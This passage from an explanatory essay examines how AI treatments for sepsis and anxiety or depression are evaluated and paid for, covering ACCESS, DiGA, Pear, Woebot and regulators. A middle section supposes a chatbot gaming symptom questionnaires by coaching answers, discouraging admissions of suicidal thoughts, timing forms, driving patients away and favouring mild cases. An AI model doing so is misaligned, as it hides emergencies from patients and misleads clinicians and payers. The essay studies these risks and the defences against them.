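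If the policy picks a single dose in each situation, one mismatch with the doctor's choice reduces a patient's weight in the estimate to zero. The patients Gottesman and colleagues studied had an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, the chance of all 13 decisions matching would be 1 in 8,192, leaving about two of the 19,275 patients to judge the policy by. Newer methods reduce this problem, but Gottesman and colleagues tried four of them and still couldn't confidently tell their trained policy from random doses or no treatment. Estimates from a model of patients were more stable but too optimistic. Some reached 70 on a scale where the doctors scored 30 and 50 would mean that nobody died.

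The method can even give a high score to a policy of never treating critically ill patients, an example considered in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021). Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their weights fall towards zero and most of the deaths drop out of the calculation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test in a sepsis simulator, where researchers could see the true outcome. A policy that looked good on the simulated records performed poorly.

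In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the AI Clinician's developers answered some of their critics. They saw no sign that their policy favoured the least sick, and pointed out that where doctors and policy disagree, the records give little evidence of which was right. They also accepted that this kind of evaluation is very difficult. That defence is fair, but the policy remains untested in the cases where it would change a patient's care. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) treats a good score on past records as an early result, to be followed by stress tests, silent trials in which doctors don't see the advice, and finally controlled studies with patients.

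### How a chatbot could game a symptom score

A chatbot has more ways to influence a questionnaire than a dosing program has to influence a death certificate. A chatbot trained to lower users' GAD-7 anxiety scores could learn to coach their answers. Shortly before the form arrives, it might tell the woman with the headache that checking a symptom is only being careful. She could then honestly tick a lower box for worrying too much, although she is checking as often as before. This is hard to forbid outright, because good therapy also changes how people interpret their symptoms. Coaching is more dangerous with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. A chatbot that made users reluctant to admit such thoughts could lower the score by up to 3 points while hiding an emergency.

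The chatbot might also learn to send the form after a soothing conversation. The GAD-7 covers the past two weeks, so one calm evening should affect it less than it affects a mood rating, but people remember that period differently when they feel better. A system can also create an apparent improvement by choosing which answers to count. Suppose a user's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the system compares the highest of four early scores with the lowest of four later ones, her anxiety will appear to fall by about 4 points even if it hasn't changed.

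A chatbot could also raise its average score by giving dull or irritating replies to patients who would lower it, so that they leave, or by referring them elsewhere. Banning referrals would do more harm, since some of these patients need a psychiatrist.

A system trained to maximise a recovery rate can score better by favouring mild cases. If recovery means ending with a score below 10, a person who starts at 11 needs to improve by 2 points, while one who starts at 20 needs to improve by 11. Surgeons seem to have responded to similar pressure. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s, the operations shifted towards healthier patients and results got worse for sicker ones. A target based on average improvement favours severe cases instead, because high scores have further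 to fall and tend to drop on their own.

The evidence for all four comes from neighbouring settings, and none of it shows a chatbot learning to game a symptom form:

| Method | What researchers have observed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching answers | A chatbot trained on ratings learned to talk users out of a booking it couldn't make | Simulated users |
| Timing the form | Anxiety and loneliness were lower just after a conversation, then rose again | Real patients and volunteers, with timing set by researchers |
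| Shedding patients | Most app users never sent a second questionnaire, and those who did differed from the rest | Real users, with no sign that a system drove them away |
| Favouring mild cases | Surgery shifted towards healthier patients | Real hospitals, through human decisions |

### Defences and their costs

The easiest protection is to have a separate program send the form on fixed dates and to hide the schedule from the chatbot. This makes check-ins somewhat less flexible, since a clinician might want an extra one during a bad week. Users can still mention to the chatbot that a form is due, and a chatbot that coaches them all the time doesn't need the schedule.

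Combining several measures helps if they go wrong for different reasons. In the earlier model of Goodhart's law, when the error has three times the variance of the benefit, only a quarter of a version's lead is real benefit. Averaging three measures with independent errors raises that share to a half. If all three are forms that the user fills in after the same coaching, their errors move together and the share stays at a quarter. Pairing a questionnaire with step counts or days at work makes more sense, although users then have to do more and give the company more private data. Someone also has to decide how to weight the measures. Zhao recommends testing how much the policy changes when the weights change, and warns against expressing absolute clinical limits only as large penalties, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

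An independent interviewer who doesn't know which version of the system a patient used can ask what happened last week instead of relying on a questionnaire. At half an hour each, interviewing the 784 people needed to detect a small difference between two versions would take 392 hours, which is practical for a yearly check but not for every training step. The interviewer also depends on the patient's own account, so coaching patients on their answers could still distort the result. Having clinicians mark transcripts would take less time, but their marks are also a proxy for recovery.

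Follow-up at six months shows when relief has worn off. But by then, more people have stopped answering, and other events in their lives have added noise to the results. If the difference between two versions is half what it was at week eight, the developer needs four times as many answers to detect it. A surrogate index would shorten the wait, but it depends on the same condition that failed in the arrhythmia trial.

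Counting everyone who disappears as a failure removes the incentive to shed patients. In the earlier example of a gentle and a demanding programme, the demanding one looked almost twice as good when judged by returned forms. If missing users are counted as not having improved, the averages become 1.5 points for the gentle programme and 1.2 for the demanding one, which correctly ranks the gentle one higher. But this also counts people who recover and delete the app as failures, as a retention target does. A system could also raise its score by sending reminders only to users who seem better. Paying staff to trace a random sample of the missing users is more expensive, but it avoids both problems.

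The best protection is probably a held-out endpoint, which the developer measures but never uses in training, like the disability questionnaire in the back-pain trial. Holding an endpoint out also means not using it to choose between versions, because that is a form of training. Xu and colleagues, for example, leave death out of their reward formula but choose among candidate formulas partly by how well each one tracks survival. The outcomes Tan and colleagues use as an outside check also overlap with what the language model was grading, including survival and recovery.

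Serious harms are the most important endpoints to hold out of training, and they require the largest trials to measure. The arrhythmia drugs killed so many people that a trial of fewer than 1,500 patients was enough to reveal the harm. If a chatbot raised a death rate by the same proportion, but such deaths were a hundred times rarer, a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

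## What payment and law reward

A trial with 80,000 participants is expensive, and a company has little reason to run one unless customers will pay more for a product that passes. Revenue also influences the training target more directly, because the managers who choose the criterion for A/B tests answer to investors who watch revenue. If revenue rises with use, someone has to defend every version that reduces use, even one that improves patients' health.

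### What a recovered patient is worth

Suppose two people start using an anxiety app in January. One recovers in month 3 and deletes it. The other uses it for 12 months and doesn't recover. With invented prices, the company earns these amounts over the year:

| Source of income | Recovers in month 3 | Stays 12 months, not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $20 a month | $60 | $240 |
| Advertising, $2 for each month of use | $6 | $24 |
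| Employer pays $20 for each month of active use | $60 | $240 |
| Employer pays $3 a month for each enrolled employee | $36 | $36 |
| Insurer pays $150 for a recovery | $150 | $0 |

On a subscription, the patient who recovers brings in a quarter as much revenue as the one who doesn't. She would have to refer three more patients like herself to make up the difference. That can happen, since a good reputation attracts customers, but a recommendation is harder to trace than a cancelled payment.

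Advertising income usually follows attention even more closely than the table suggests, because longer sessions have room for more advertisements. OpenAI, which says it does not optimise for time spent, announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT but keep them away from conversations about health and mental health. Under that policy, the company earns no advertising income directly from an anxious user's questions about headaches, but it may still earn some if the same user stays to plan a holiday.

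When an employer pays a flat fee for every enrolled employee, the company selling the app earns nothing extra from use, at least until the contract ends. Each session costs the company money, so it profits most from employees who never open the app. At renewal, the employer asks what it has bought, and usage is the easiest thing for the company to show. A flat fee can therefore lead the company back to an engagement target a year later.

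When the company is paid for recovery, the patient who recovers becomes the more profitable of the two. If the service costs $5 a month to run, the company makes $135 on that patient and loses $60 on the one who doesn't recover. It has a strong reason to treat people quickly, but also to avoid those who look unlikely to recover. It must also pay for months of care before it receives anything, which is hard for a small firm.

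### Medicare's payments for lower scores

The largest test of payment by result for this kind of product began on 5 July 2026. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, will run the test, called ACCESS, for ten years. Companies join voluntarily and care for patients using technology such as apps, video calls and connected devices. The first conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, heart and kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety. Sutton and Shiff (2025), officials of the Medicare agency, CMS, defend the approach in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*. They argue that paying for set activities limits innovation and raises costs, while paying for results leaves clinicians free to use whatever improves health.

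For depression and anxiety, CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* allows $180 for a patient's first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 in the first year, and the patient pays the rest unless the company waives it. A patient counts as a success if she meets the target on both questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Score at start | Target |
|---|---|---|
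| PHQ-9 (depression) | 10 or more | Fall of at least 5 points |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | Below 10 | Still below 10 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 10 or more | Fall of at least 4 points |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | Below 10 | Still below 10 |

To enter the first-year programme, a patient must score at least 10 on either the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire or the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. A patient who starts with a GAD-7 of 14 and a PHQ-9 of 8 counts as a success only if they finish at 10 or lower on the GAD-7 and 9 or lower on the PHQ-9. Patients who drop out count as failures, so a company can't improve its results by driving them away.

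Medicare pays $12 a month for the first six months and withholds the other $72 until the year is over. If at least half of a company's patients succeed, it receives everything. Below that, CMS's *ACCESS Model Request for Applications* reduces the full payment in proportion, but never by more than half:

| Patients who succeed | Medicare pays per patient |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | $144.00 |
| 40% | $115.20 |
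| 30% | $86.40 |
| 25% or fewer | $72.00 |

This formula gives companies an uneven incentive. In a group of 100 patients, each extra success between 25 and 50 raises the payment by $2.88 per patient, or $288 in total, but the fifty-first adds nothing to the payment. CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which should give successful companies some reason to keep improving.

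A company may also come close to the threshold without helping much. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by an average of 4.2 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks. If their improvements were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 44% would have met the 5-point target. A company with that success rate would collect 88% of the full payment. Medicare patients may improve less on their own than people who answered an advertisement for an AI therapist, and some won't send a final form. Still, Medicare pays for improvement from any cause. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, Medicare may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group. This would help Medicare judge the whole scheme, but the payment formula does not subtract the control group's improvement from a company's results.

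The timing rules are also generous. A company treating depression or anxiety can submit its final scores up to 180 days before the end of the year, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. The company can therefore wait for a good fortnight in the second half of the year and report the scores from then. The January application rules had required final results at the end of the year, even for patients who reached their targets early, so that improvements would last. CMS still collects the later scores for monitoring and could use them to identify companies whose patients keep relapsing.

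The company that collects these questionnaires also has money at stake. The January rules also required a questionnaire on disability and daily functioning, but CMS has since made it optional until the end of 2027.

The formula also affects referrals. CMS can cut payments by up to 25% if more than 10% of a company's patients start certain services, including a psychiatric assessment, elsewhere for the same condition. If 20% do, the cut is 11%. CMS does this to avoid paying twice for the same care, and it applies only the larger of this cut and the cut for poor results. A chatbot trained to protect this payment might send too few people to a psychiatrist, even though CMS requires companies to refer patients whose needs exceed what they offer.

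Even under this scheme, a company must deliver "active care", which includes patient engagement and monitoring, to claim each month's payment. Occasional check-ins are enough, and CMS does not require a particular number or length. A patient who recovers in month 3 stays enrolled for the year, so the company can keep billing if it keeps checking on her. For two such patients, the scheme therefore falls between a monthly fee and a payment for recovery. Both bring in the first $72, and the rest depends on how the whole group does.

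### Easy patients and low fees

CMS set most targets relative to each patient's starting point to give companies less reason to avoid severe cases, as surgeons seem to have done when their death rates were published. A patient who starts at 22 on the PHQ-9 needs the same 5-point fall as one who starts at 12, and may achieve it more easily. Companies also have limited ability to remove patients after enrolling them, and cannot exclude a whole condition. They can still choose where to advertise and ask CMS to approve further exclusions.

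*Assessing ACCESS*, a review by the consultancy McDermott+, points out that the flat fee does not adjust for how ill a patient is. Somebody with severe depression, poor eyesight and no one to help with the phone may need five hours of a clinician's time, while another patient needs none. At $100 an hour, the first patient would cost the company $500 and bring in at most $180. A company could therefore meet every target and still lose money on the patients who need the most help.

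Low fees may also drive out companies that rely more on human staff. In *‘The economics just don’t work’*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, Anh Kremer, an executive at a Minnesota mental-health provider, says she welcomed the idea of ACCESS until she saw the rates. Companies can't bill Medicare's usual fees for the same patients during the year. A chatbot that costs a few dollars a month to run fits the budget much better than a therapist, so the fees favour automation whether or not automated care works as well.

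By April, CMS had accepted more than 150 applicants to its ACCESS model, including Limbic, Headspace and Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, though acceptance did not guarantee participation (CMS, 2026). Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* (2026) reports that 160 organisations were taking part across all the conditions by September. CMS will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorders and quitting smoking in spring 2027. Health plans covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. The first patients complete their year in July 2027, so it is too early to know how many companies will earn the full amount.

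### Germany counts use as well as health

In Germany, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, and public health insurers pay for them. The makers set their own price at first and then negotiate. The insurers' national association, the GKV-Spitzenverband, reports an average starting price of €544 and an average negotiated price of €227. Insurers spent over €170 million on about 690,000 prescribed apps in 2025.

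A 2024 law requires that, from January 2026, at least 20% of the payment depend on measures of success, including how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their health (Winkler and Fuerstenau, 2025). On a price of €227, that is about €45. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) dates the detailed rules for collecting these data to 1 February 2026.

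Use, satisfaction and health can therefore all affect what a German app earns. How much each will count is less clear, because manufacturers and insurers have to agree on the performance-based part of the price. Arnold et al. (2025), in *Stellschrauben für erfolgreiche Governance-Strukturen bei DiGA*, also suggested that the price might draw on use, self-reported improvement and satisfaction.

Insurers have a reasonable case for counting use, because once a patient activates a prescribed app, the insurer has to pay for it even if she hardly uses it. But frequency of use, like return visits, doesn't distinguish practice from compulsive checking. Insurers could avoid most of this problem by setting a minimum level of use that shows the patient tried the treatment, and paying nothing extra for use beyond it.

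The German health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) gave a different reason in its draft of the rules, which was to make use and satisfaction public so that apps would compete on quality. SVDGV's *DiGA-Report* (2025), from the digital health industry's association, calls the link between measured outcomes and payment a first step. VDGH's *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026), a lobbying entry from the diagnostics industry, opposes it, arguing that the work is out of proportion to the likely results and that voluntary participation distorts the data. The second objection is a good one, because if only willing patients answer, a company with €45 at stake per prescription has a reason to encourage satisfied patients to respond. ACCESS avoids this by counting missing patients as failures.

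### Two companies with clinical evidence

Pear Therapeutics sold prescription apps in the United States before either scheme existed. Its first, reSET, was a 12-week course for people with addictions. In 2017 it became the first app of its kind authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In the trial behind that decision, which covered patients with alcohol, cocaine, cannabis or stimulant problems, 40.3% of those who used the program stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who had only the usual treatment.

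Investors valued Pear at about $1.6 billion when it agreed to go public in 2021. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its assets sold for about $6 million. Corey McCann, its chief executive, wrote that the company had shown that doctors would prescribe its apps, patients would use them, and the apps improved health and saved money. He blamed the failure on insurers, who could still refuse to pay, and on poor market conditions.

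His account fits the problem of a clinical outcome that no one will pay for, but it comes from the head of a failed company, and insurers had reasons for doubt. Pear's app for opioid addiction won clearance because it kept more patients in treatment for 12 weeks (82.4%, compared with 68.4%). Staying in treatment matters a great deal in opioid addiction, but it is a measure of retention. Pear also spent heavily on a sales force before insurers had agreed to pay. Medicare began paying for some authorised mental-health apps in January 2025, nearly two years after the company failed.

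Woebot Health shut down its app, which had about 1.5 million users, on 30 June 2025. The app's replies came from scripts written by the company's staff, and the company had published small trials with encouraging results. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason for the shutdown was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said AI was moving faster than the FDA, which had not settled how to handle the language models she wanted to use.

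Pear had authorisation but too few paying insurers, while Woebot ran into difficulty before it had authorisation. Their cases suggest that good trial results are not enough to support a company unless an insurer has already agreed what it will pay for them. Two companies can't show that clinical proof never pays, though, and both also had ordinary business problems. ACCESS provides such an agreement, but $180 a year may not cover the cost of the trials.

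The law adds to the imbalance. In the United States, software marketed as a treatment for depression is generally a medical device and may need FDA authorisation before sale, while software marketed only for general wellness typically doesn't. A company can therefore sell a comforting chatbot with no evidence that it treats anything, but a competitor that wants to claim a clinical benefit has to pay for trials first.

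### What regulators ask

In November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers how to judge mental-health devices built on generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then harder cases, such as one sold without a prescription or used by children. The FDA asked what evidence a maker should supply before sale and how to monitor the product afterwards.

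This kind of review lets developers train on any target, then tests how patients fare. It works much like a held-out endpoint, but only until the company retrains the chatbot, so monitoring after sale matters more for these devices than for most.

The FDA has since created a pilot, called TEMPO, that could help companies in Woebot's position. Makers of some digital devices can ask the agency not to enforce its usual authorisation requirement while they serve ACCESS patients. In return, according to CMS, they collect data on safety and performance that could support a later application. Patients must consent after learning that the device is part of a pilot. This lets companies earn money while they gather evidence, but it exposes patients to products whose benefits nobody has yet established.

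The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has asked more directly about income. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Snap, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law. It took almost four years to publish a report from an earlier study of social media and video services. At that pace, it would publish this one in 2029.

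California came close to regulating engagement itself. An earlier draft of its companion chatbot law, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that passage before the bill passed. The final law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. They must start reporting on their crisis procedures in July 2027.

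The passage would have covered the guilt-inducing replies that researchers found companion apps giving when users said goodbye. Read literally, it could also have covered a chatbot's reminders to finish an exposure exercise or come back to fill in the week-eight questionnaire. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether it can meet a user's social needs, so a friendly therapy chatbot might well have qualified. Some patients would have lost reminders that helped them complete their treatment.

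A narrower rule could avoid this. Another California bill from the same year, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably put engagement ahead of their own safety rules, or put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. That test would usually allow a reminder to finish an exercise but might rule out a plea not to leave. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. A rule about priorities would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to see the training rewards and the criteria for choosing between versions of the chatbot, as well as its replies.
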